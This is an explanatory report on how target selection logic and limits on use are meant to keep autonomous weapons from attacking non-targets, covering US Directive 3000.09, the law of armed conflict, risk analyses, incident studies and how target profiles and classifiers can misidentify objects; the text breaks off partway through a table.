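# How target selection logic and limits on use are meant to keep autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong people and objects

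## The rule on non-targets and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. An older example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars. The Harpy is a loitering munition. It waits over an area until its sensor picks up a radar signal, then flies into the source and destroys itself in the attack. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US military's definition.

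Suppose a commander launches a weapon of this kind to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of enemy coast. Airports, weather services and merchant ships run radars too, and so do the commander's own forces and the navies of neutral countries. An air-defence radar may stand beside a block of flats, or its crew may have surrendered while the drone was circling. What the drone hits depends largely on its selection and engagement logic and its concept of employment, both of which people settle before the launch. The selection and engagement logic is the set of rules, coded or learned, that sorts sensor readings into targets and everything else and triggers an attack. The concept of employment is the plan for what the drone will be used against, where, when, for how long and under whose supervision.

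US policy treats target selection logic and limits on use together as the safeguard for anything that is not a target. The policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which addresses non-targets by name in paragraph 4.1.c(3). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update of the directive. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

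### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense considers a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where an operator is always a person. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let a person end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. They count as autonomous because they still select and engage targets without waiting for anyone's input.

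Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross, many states and many scholars share it. They object that it covers too much, including missiles that home on radar signals, missile-defence interceptors and even landmines. The department avoids some of that breadth by excluding mines, cyber capabilities and unguided munitions from the directive. A landmine can therefore fit the definition of an autonomous weapon and still fall outside the rule on non-targets. Lundgren and Wood also point out that, on a strict reading, a definition based on what a weapon *can* do could exclude a malfunctioning weapon, which is a problem for a policy concerned with failures.

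A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and home in at the end by itself, but the operator decides what to attack. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Protecting everyone else therefore depends on how crews use the missile as well as on the missile itself.

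Hard cases depend on what "specific" means. In 2023 the department added a definition of a specific target group as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or a type, such as a model of tank. A drone that an operator sends after the radars of one identified battery might count as semi-autonomous, but one sent after "air-defence radars" would not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original text in 2012, considers this the most significant clarification in the new version.

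Just Security finds the boundary still loose. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The drones could then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The glossary does not settle whether an operator has selected those tanks, and Just Security thinks that the chain of human judgement has arguably broken. The answer matters to anyone else in the area, because the drones' sensors would pass over objects that no person has looked at.

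Whether a weapon is used autonomously depends on its operators' orders as well as its design. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision on each target, so forces use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The department has partly anticipated this. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, whatever mode its users prefer, though some defensive systems are exempt.

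The definition of target selection changed slightly between the two editions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", and the 2023 edition defined it as the identification of a target "for engagement". The older wording describes a decision to attack, while the newer wording mostly describes recognition, and only "for engagement" implies a decision. The change probably makes little practical difference to the rule on non-targets, which mentions both selection and engagement. The two steps are still worth keeping apart, because a weapon can identify an object correctly in circumstances where it should not fire.

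### What paragraph 4.1.c(3) requires

The paragraph is one of seven items that the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to verify before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development. They must confirm that "the combination of the system's design and concept of employment" "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The paragraph gives examples in brackets: the weapon's target selection and engagement logic, and other relevant processes or measures. The list for the second approval, before fielding, does not repeat this sentence. For that approval, the officials look at testing, whose standard must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

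The requirement was new in 2023. The corresponding list from 2012 had five items, on human judgement, the duration of engagements, safety features, test plans and legal review, and none of them mentioned non-targets. The closest was the item on safety features, in which the Department of Defense wanted a design that minimised failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". Scharre calls the 2023 sentence an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they may attack something other than the intended target.

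The new sentence also covers weapons that attack the wrong thing while working as designed. Safety features guard mainly against breakdowns and enemy tampering. A radar-hunting drone can function properly and still dive on an airport radar, because its engineers gave it no way to tell one from a military radar. The 2012 text could be stretched to cover this case by calling it a failure, since its definition of failure included unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the 2023 sentence, officials have to ask about non-targets whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

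They also have to ask it about the weapon and the plan together. A drone that homes on any strong radar signal might pass if the plan confines it to a patch of open sea that civilian shipping has left, but fail if the plan sends it over a coast with an airport. A drone that is better at telling radars apart could pass with a less restrictive plan. Scharre, commenting on a neighbouring item in the list, says that how forces use an autonomous weapon can affect its safety and even its lawfulness, and that reviewers should therefore consider it in the context of an intended use.

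The drawback of this flexibility is that part of the safeguard lies outside the machine, in orders that a commander may loosen or a unit may misread. A favourable finding about a weapon and its plan of use does not carry over to the same weapon under another plan, so the department asks for a new review when a change of algorithm, target set or environment takes a modified weapon outside what officials approved.

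"Accounts for" is weaker than "eliminates" or "prevents". On an ordinary reading, developers have to identify the risks to non-targets and do something about them. Some risk may remain afterward, and the paragraph gives no figure for how much.

The closing words make intent the standard, which matters more because the glossary does not define "non-target". On the natural reading, which borrows from the definition of unintended engagement, a non-target is any person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. That is a wider class than civilians. It includes medical staff and others whom the law protects, friendly troops, neutral ships, and even an enemy lorry that the commander has chosen to spare. The same words may also mean that the commander's purpose determines how much risk to non-targets is tolerable. The sentence allows either reading, or both.

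A test of intent has two weaknesses. First, engineers have to translate a commander's purpose into a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as indicating a target, and the profile may not capture everything the commander meant. Second, a weapon can pass the test even when the commander intends something unlawful or has not considered what else is in the area. To guard against this, the department separately requires a legal review of each weapon, and requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates one to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

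### Unintended engagement and the acceptable level

In the 2023 text, an unintended engagement is the use of force "against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not intend as the targets of US military operations. The term includes any collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition had the same words about collateral damage, but it referred to force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that human operators did not intend as targets.

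Human Rights Watch objected that the change narrowed the term from any unintended harm to force directed at an unintended target. It argued that the department would still try to avoid a weapon that targeted a civilian, but would take no steps against one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official said instead that the purpose was to broaden the term to "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted".

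Each of them is right about part of the change. If a drone dives at an airport radar, misses and damages nothing, the 2012 definition does not cover the event, but the 2023 definition does because the drone used force against the wrong thing. This case supports the official. If a drone instead hits the intended radar and, in doing so, cuts the power to a clinic, the 2012 wording, taken literally, covers the damage to the clinic. The 2023 wording covers that damage only as collateral damage, and so only if it goes beyond what law, rules and intent permit.

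Human Rights Watch quotes the new definition without its words on collateral damage, which makes the narrowing look larger than it is. Even with those words included, the narrowing may be smaller than it looks, because the 2012 definition also refers to "unacceptable" collateral damage, which suggests that it was never meant to cover the acceptable kind.

The glossary covers how far developers must reduce the risk in its definition of "failure". A failure is any actual or perceived loss of intended function, from causes including human error, faulty software, jamming and decoys. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a sentence to the 2012 definition to explain that minimising failure means making unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, down to "acceptable levels", in a weapon that can still carry out its mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging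 targets. Scharre takes the addition to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

A weapon that never fires has no unintended engagements and no military use. Any adjustment that makes a weapon hold fire more readily protects non-targets but also lets more real targets go, so a standard that required only the least possible risk would amount to a ban. Human Rights Watch accepts that never engaging might be the appropriate outcome for weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and it wants those weapons prohibited. The disagreement is therefore about whether to weigh risk against usefulness for every autonomous weapon or to ban some outright.

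The department attached no number to "acceptable", and the glossary does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Elsewhere in the directive, the department tasks the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering with overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects to help answer how safe such a weapon needs to be. Another wording change has a similar effect to the new sentence on failure. In 2012, testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, but since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre and Human Rights Watch, who disagree about much else, both regard this as a softer requirement.

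### Three legal rules and three kinds of harm

The law of armed conflict applies whatever level of risk the department accepts. Its main written rules on conducting attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. It still regards its forces as bound by the basic principles of distinction and proportionality.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The protocol also prohibits attacks with any means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" (quoted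 in Lundgren and Wood) or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to alter its own programming in the field could breach this rule because it might be too unpredictable to direct.

Proportionality governs attacks on lawful targets. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Some civilian harm can therefore be lawful. Harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, and lawyers usually describe the comparison as a judgement for a reasonable commander with the information available at the time.

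Precautions in attack are duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. A loitering munition makes that last duty harder to meet, since a long time may pass between the commander's last look at the area and the strike.

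The coastal radar mission can go wrong under these rules in three ways, and a measure that prevents one may not help prevent the others.

The drone may attack the wrong thing, such as an airport radar that it classes as an air-defence radar. This is the clearest case of an unintended engagement, and if the object is civilian, it is also the harm that the rule of distinction exists to prevent. The directive covers more than the law here, because a strike on a friendly warship is also an unintended engagement, while the rule of distinction protects civilians and has little bearing on such a strike.

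An autonomous weapon may also harm bystanders near its intended target. For example, a drone may hit the right radar but also kill people in the flats next door. Better recognition would not have saved them, because the drone identified the radar correctly. The useful information would have been how many people were in the flats at that hour and how far the blast would reach. Proportionality applies, and the department counts the deaths as an unintended engagement only if they exceed what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

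The last possibility is that the drone correctly recognises a target that has lost its military status. The radar's crew may have surrendered while it goes on transmitting, or a civil authority may have taken it over to guide relief flights. In both cases, every sensor reading still matches the target. The law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot tell them from soldiers who are still fighting, according to an NPR report cited in the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

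The directive's definition is hardest to apply to this case, because the answer depends on how precisely one describes the commander's intent. The drone did what he wanted if he meant to destroy radars of that type, but it attacked a non-target if he meant to destroy the enemy's working air defences.

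## Why attacking the wrong thing is the central concern

Most faults in a weapon do little more than waste the shot. If the motor does not light, the missile stays on its rail, and if the seeker fails, the missile may well come down in an empty field. A fault in target selection is worse because the motor, guidance and warhead still work, and the weapon attacks something that nobody chose.

Any weapon can hit the wrong thing, but a gunner who fires at a bus, mistaking it for a troop carrier, has at least looked at the bus and could have looked again. The person who launches a Harpy drone does not know which object it will hit, when, or exactly where. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describe weapons that engage specific targets the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating them. An error that arises after launch may therefore lead to an attack without any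 further human decision. A supervisor can sometimes stop the attack, but only if they notice the error in time, so most of the protection for non-targets has to come from the selection logic and the plan of use.

Public debate has focused on the same risk. The United Nations holds talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. After four years of these talks, civilian casualties were still the "predominant concern", according to CNA (2018), an American non-profit that analyses military operations. Military leaders also worried about friendly fire.

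### How much damage before someone can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre treats a weapon's risk as the probability that it fails together with the consequences if it does. He leaves law and morality aside, assumes that the weapon behaves properly under most conditions, and examines what happens when it does not.

His main concept is damage potential, the harm a weapon could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Part of this is inherent hazard, which depends on the armament, the kind of target and the surroundings. The rest depends on how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. If a faulty weapon attacks wrong targets at a steady rate, the number of wrong attacks is that rate multiplied by the time until correction, up to the limit of its ammunition.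 At six attacks an hour, an operator who steps in after twenty minutes is too late to stop two. If the radio link is down for three hours and the weapon carries eight missiles, it will fire all eight.

Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy, and two are drones he invented. All four could use the same seeker and algorithm, and he supposes that they share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

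| Weapon | Who chooses the individual target | Room to search | Wrong attacks before anyone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator | About four and a half minutes of flight, with a narrow field of view | One per launch |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One per drone, but drones already in the air may be beyond recall |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A remote operator, who approves each strike | A wide area, but each missile goes to one approved target | Usually one, after which the operator can withhold approval |
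| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

The flaw is the same in each row, but the possible damage ranges from one wrong strike to a wrong strike with every munition carried. Autonomy also affects how likely the first error is. A Harpy searches for longer and scans more objects than a HARM, so it has more chances to misclassify one. The operator's decision also differs, because a HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands among houses, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars across the whole search area is acceptable.

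Scharre assumes the same flaw in each weapon, so his comparison shows how bad a failure could be, not how often each would fail. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He also assumes that the semi-autonomous drone's operator gets enough information to make a real decision. If the operator approved every request without looking, the drone would use up its weapons just as the autonomous version would.

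### When every copy has the same flaw

Armed forces usually buy many copies of a weapon. Scharre argues that they should add up the damage that every copy in use at the same time could do, since copies running the same software are likely to have the same flaws.

Suppose a hundred gunners each face an ambiguous object, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly firing, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.01, or one. The chance of no wrong attacks is about 37%, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million.

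Now suppose that a hundred autonomous weapons run the same software in the same surroundings, and that one flaw makes all of them attack the wrong thing in 1% of situations. The expected number of wrong attacks per situation is again one (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1), but they happen a hundred at a time, with none in the other 99% of situations.

The gunners and the weapons differ in how widely the number of wrong attacks varies around the average. For *n* shooters with error probability *p*, the variance of that number is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two shooters. With independent gunners, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. With a fully shared flaw, *ρ* is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 3.3. An official who compared only average error rates would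 judge the gunners and the weapons equally safe.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Gunners share some mistakes, for instance when the same false intelligence report reaches all of them, and weapons spread over a large front will not all meet the condition that triggers the flaw. Still, Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake, whereas he recounts how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific all lost their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

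The harm from a shared flaw depends partly on how quickly the weapons are launched. A commander who launches a hundred weapons one at a time, and can see the results, may hold back the other ninety-nine if the first hits the wrong target. Nobody can do that if all hundred are already in the air and out of contact. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find the flaw can correct it in every copy, whereas retraining one gunner does not improve the others.

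### What a person at the trigger did and did not prevent

If the danger comes from removing the last human decision, the obvious remedy is to restore it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked states to require meaningful human control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack".

A CNA study checked the assumption behind such demands against the record of US operations since 2001 by reviewing incidents and earlier military analyses. It describes six incidents in detail, three that harmed civilians and three in which forces hit their own side. In five of them, people chose the target and fired. In the sixth, a Patriot air-defence battery fired automatically seconds after its operator enabled it.

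In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for insurgents and attacked them, killing one and wounding four. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. The soldiers saw four figures who seemed to be digging and moving rocks near a place from which they had come under attack before, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They took the figures for men because they wore no headscarves, but the girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass. After a firefight in February 2010, a sniper shot a farmer who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon.

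The third civilian case, in Uruzgan that same month, took much longer. The crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and mistook them for enemy forces. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but the warning did not reach the US team on the ground, whose commander had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

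Missing information also contributed to the friendly-fire cases in Iraq in 2003. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered if it was a panel marking them as friendly. Their controller told them no friendly forces were nearby, so they concluded that the orange objects were rockets. They killed one British soldier and wounded four. At Nasiriyah, a company of Marines called for air support without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of them. The aircraft made at least eight attacks, and American fire killed at least ten Marines.

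Wider figures suggest that these were not isolated events. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, which contradicts the common belief that such casualties are mostly bystanders near a valid target. In the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%.

CNA concludes that control over the trigger alone does not protect civilians adequately, and that judgement earlier in the process can do more. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. Before an operation, staff studied normal civilian life in the area, and commanders positioned snipers so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or the troops. This is a before-and-after comparison in a changing war, so other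 causes may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the incidents. For example, the soldiers in Kunar might have held fire if they had known that girls cut grass on that ridge.

An analysis of strikes in Afghanistan, cited by CNA, found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. Many people had expected drones to harm fewer civilians because they have high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the process around the strikes, including a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information, and says the finding applies only to that period and setting.

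The study does not show that the person at the trigger is useless, because CNA chose incidents in which people failed and so could not measure how often people stopped a wrong attack. Scharre describes a crew that stopped one in Kosovo in 1999. They were steering a missile from an F-15E toward the reported position of a Serbian radar when, seconds before impact, they saw what looked like a church steeple and ditched the missile in a field. The recording showed a church and no identifiable radar. People limited the damage even in CNA's cases. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan, for example, stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. CNA still calls human judgement essential and wants it throughout the process of choosing targets.

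### Whether machines could hit fewer wrong targets

Human error on this scale supports an argument for autonomous weapons. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, predicts in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots will eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It has no fear or anger. It need not force new information to fit what it expects, a human habit that he links to the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, in a team with human soldiers, it could report their misconduct.

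Self-preservation is the reason that best fits CNA's cases. The soldiers in Kunar and the sniper fired because they thought the figures in front of them were a threat. A machine that its owners were willing to lose could have waited, but so could a remotely operated machine. This benefit therefore comes from moving the soldier out of danger and does not require the machine to choose the target. Distance did not prevent the Uruzgan attack, where the drone crew were in no danger but believed they were protecting others.

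The claims about sensing and information depend on software classifying objects correctly under changing conditions. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that a classifier can lose accuracy as conditions in a war diverge from its training data, for example when an army changes its uniforms. They offer no measurements of the effect.

Arkin's evidence on human conduct comes largely from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported damaging property unnecessarily or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. These disturbing answers measure misconduct and attitudes, not how often a well-meaning soldier mistakes a civilian for a fighter. In 2010 Arkin wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. In a later essay, *Lethal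 Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he limits the prediction to narrow situations, expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

The United States made a broader case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. It lists five ways to spare civilians: munitions that disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated target selection and engagement, and less need for immediate fire in self-defence. Only the fourth concerns a weapon's choice of target, and most of its examples are about how accurately a weapon hits a target that a person has already chosen. In Vietnam, for instance, hundreds of sorties over seven years failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided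 bombs succeeded. Guidance prevented a great many stray bombs, but people had selected the bridge. A more relevant example is a bomb with submunitions that detect and attack individual armoured vehicles. The paper gives no measured comparison between the submunitions' choices and a person's.

The other sources don't give a human error rate to compare it with either. Half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan came from misidentification, but that figure doesn't measure the share of decisions that were wrong. To calculate that share, an analyst would need to know how many people and vehicles the soldiers examined and rightly left alone. The figure of 19 in 109 has the same limitation. The drone study did compare rates, but people chose the targets for both kinds of aircraft.

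CNA recommends comparing the rates at which autonomous and other weapons hit things by mistake. The comparison is fair only if both do the same job in the same place. A weapon used against warships on the open sea would probably make fewer mistakes than a patrol in a village, regardless of which is better at identifying targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military system often do not transfer to another, and that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on context and limits on use than on the system itself. For the same reasons, one system's success may not carry over to another system or setting.

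The comparison should also show people at their best. Planners choosing a weapon today could give soldiers the planning methods introduced in 2009 and software that helps them recognise objects. Scharre calls the choice between people and machines a false one because a person with such software may do better than either alone. A fair test would also count the real targets that each side let go, since holding fire has drawbacks too.

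A lower error rate per attack would not guarantee less harm. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong thing in two of every hundred attacks, and an autonomous weapon in only one. If cheap weapons led the force to attack four times as often, the number of wrong attacks would double. The timing of errors also matters, because a flaw shared by many weapons can cause as many errors in one afternoon as would be expected over years.

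If autonomous weapons did better in such a comparison, that would be an argument for using them. CNA suggests that their use might then count as a feasible precaution under Additional Protocol I, and Arkin says there might be a moral imperative to use them. For now, the claim that they do better is plausible for some narrow tasks, but nobody in this debate has produced the numbers to establish it.

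### Concerns that accuracy would not settle

Some critics would object even to an autonomous weapon that never hit a wrong target, because they think a machine should not choose targets at all. A better target profile or a smaller search area would not satisfy them.

The objection from dignity applies even when the weapon identifies its target correctly. On this view, it is wrong to kill someone when no human has considered whether that person should die, so an enemy soldier is wronged if a weapon kills him because his sensor readings matched a profile. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concludes that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban. The objection is weaker against a weapon that only shoots down incoming missiles, since it does not target people.

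A related worry is that a lawful attack may still be wrong. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports a lecture in which Scharre, a former soldier, recalled a young girl whom he and his fellow soldiers had spared. He believes that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her. It could have done so even with perfect recognition, because its rules would not have included a reason to hold back.

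For others, the main issue is who answers for a death. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the UN expert group stated in its 2018 report that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Accuracy would help by preventing cases in which a machine kills civilians and the commander, programmer and manufacturer blame one another. But it would not determine who is responsible when a weapon precisely carries out an unlawful order. Arkin replies that a human must always bear the responsibility, whether scientist, policymaker, commander or soldier. That rules out blaming the machine but leaves open how to divide the blame among people who each controlled only part of the result.

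Greater accuracy could increase the danger of escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that small, stealthy or low-flying weapons, especially in swarms, create new possibilities for a surprise attack that disarms the other side. A government that fears for its nuclear forces or their command system has more reason to fear weapons that find those targets reliably.

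Escalation can also begin with a single attack on a correctly identified target. Scharre imagines an autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis, before any fighting has started. It finds an enemy radar and destroys it, although its commander had not meant to open fire. The directive would class this as an unintended engagement, so the concern about escalation overlaps here with the rule on non-targets. However, better target recognition would not have prevented the attack.

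Two opposing systems might also provoke each other faster than people could react. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Analysts dispute the causes, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators later introduced trading halts for when prices drop too fast. No regulator could halt two opposing armies, so each would have to build its own way to stop its systems.

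## How a weapon recognises a target

An autonomous weapon's software turns sensor readings into a label such as "rocket launcher" or "other vehicle", and the weapon attacks or holds fire largely based on that label. Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons policy, describes the process in its 2019 paper *Target Profiles* as a sequence of sensing, analysis and force, in which no person evaluates the readings. The analysis itself has several steps, and an error in an early step carries through to the later ones.

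### One lorry, from camera to label

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to find mobile rocket launchers in farmland, and a civilian lorry carrying drainpipes drives through. The lorry is not a target, but it is about the size of a launcher and has a row of tubes on its back. In some designs, a single program does several of the steps below at once.

The camera first turns light or heat into a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and can permanently lose detail in the process. If it spreads 1,000 pixels across a view 20 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 35 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. The eight-metre lorry takes up about 23 pixels, but a pipe 30 centimetres across is less than one pixel wide, so no later step can reliably distinguish a drainpipe from a launch tube in that picture. At 250 metres, the pipe would be about three pixels wide.

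Detection software then searches the picture for anything that stands out from the background and draws a box around it. It has not yet identified the lorry as a lorry. The software may miss a launcher under trees or, with an infrared camera, box a sun-warmed rock. It may also put the lorry and a trailer parked beside it into one box, which produces a shape that neither has.

Tracking joins the boxes from successive pictures into the path of a single object, with a position and a speed. If a lorry passes behind a barn and another vehicle comes out on the far side, the software may treat the two as the same vehicle and apply anything it had worked out about the first to the second.

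Next, the software reduces the pixels in the box to a smaller set of features, such as the vehicle's length, the position of its hottest part and the presence of parallel tubes. If none of these features captures a detail that a person might notice, such as a builders' merchant's name on the cab door, that detail has no further influence.

The software compares the features with the target profile and works out how well they match. The error at this stage may be in the profile. If the profile specifies only a heavy vehicle with parallel tubes on its back, the lorry matches, even though the camera and the software have worked as designed.

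The output is a score for each class, for example 0.83 for "rocket launcher", 0.14 for "lorry" and 0.03 for "other". The score measures how closely the vehicle resembles the class, which is not necessarily the probability that it belongs to that class. How high the score must be before the weapon attacks is a separate decision.

### Why things outside the intended class can match

A gunner needs only a target's location, but a weapon that searches for its own targets needs a description of them in terms its sensors can measure. Sensors cannot measure military status, because it depends on an object's role in the fighting. The description, called a target profile, therefore uses something measurable as a stand-in, or proxy, for what the commander means to attack.

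Landmines have the simplest profiles. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but civilians, cattle and cars also fit the profile. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms would not explode under most people on foot, but it would still destroy a bus.

How much a poor match matters depends on the surroundings. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose that *m* armoured vehicles and *c* civilian ones have their engines running in the search area, and that the weapon is equally likely to find any of them first. The chance that its single shot hits an armoured vehicle is *m*/(*m* + *c*). For five armoured vehicles and no civilian ones, that is 100%, but adding 45 civilian cars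 and lorries lowers it to 10% for the same weapon.

Article 36 concludes that commanders need to know everything that falls within a profile, including things its designers never meant to attack. Testing has to provide this information. If testers try the heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and report that it "targets armoured vehicles", a commander near a busy road won't know whether it would also attack civilian vehicles. Designers can narrow the profile, but a narrow profile may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the expected pattern.

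Another proposal is to give the weapon a second profile, listing things that should make it hold fire, such as an ambulance near the target. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian in case of doubt, because the list protects only what the sensors can recognise. It would protect a marked ambulance but not a family car taking a wounded person to hospital. The objection is weaker if engineers add the list to a target profile that is already sound, since the list can then only prevent attacks, and stronger if they use it to justify a less strict target profile.

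### What people select before launch

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues from NATO doctrine that target selection is a long process of narrowing down rather than a single choice by a person or a machine. In a planned operation, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Staff then find candidates and build a file on each, intelligence officers check the sources, and reviewers decide whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders rank and approve the targets that remain. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out must confirm that the object in front of them is the one in the file.

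Sari thinks no deployed weapon can do all of this. To do so, a weapon would need the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters, as well as a way to judge whether a source is reliable. At the other extreme, a missile that homes in on a target somebody has already picked selects nothing. The autonomous weapons in dispute lie between these two. People do part of the selecting when they choose a category, build the profile and set the search area, and the weapon then finds individual objects that match.

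The word "identify" causes similar confusion. Sari finds at least five meanings in the Geneva talks:

- detecting that an object is there at all
- confirming that an object is the particular target a person chose
- matching an object to a profile
- building the profile before launch
- deciding that an object is, in law, a military objective.

The munition over the farmland "identifies" the lorry in that it detects the lorry and matches it to the profile, but nobody has established that the lorry is a military objective. In September 2025, delegates discussed a definition based on scanning an area and matching objects to a profile, but the chair's draft of December 2025 left it out. The June 2026 draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, except those for which personnel determine the specific target or group of targets. It still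 does not define "identify", so a government or manufacturer that says its drone "identifies targets" could mean any of the five.

### Four families of weapon

Profiles differ mainly in what the sensors measure, and this largely determines which non-targets resemble the targets.

| Family | What the sensors measure | What fits the profile | Non-targets that may also fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive guns, such as the Phalanx | Speed and trajectory, by radar | An object flying fast towards the ship | Friendly or civilian aircraft on a similar course |
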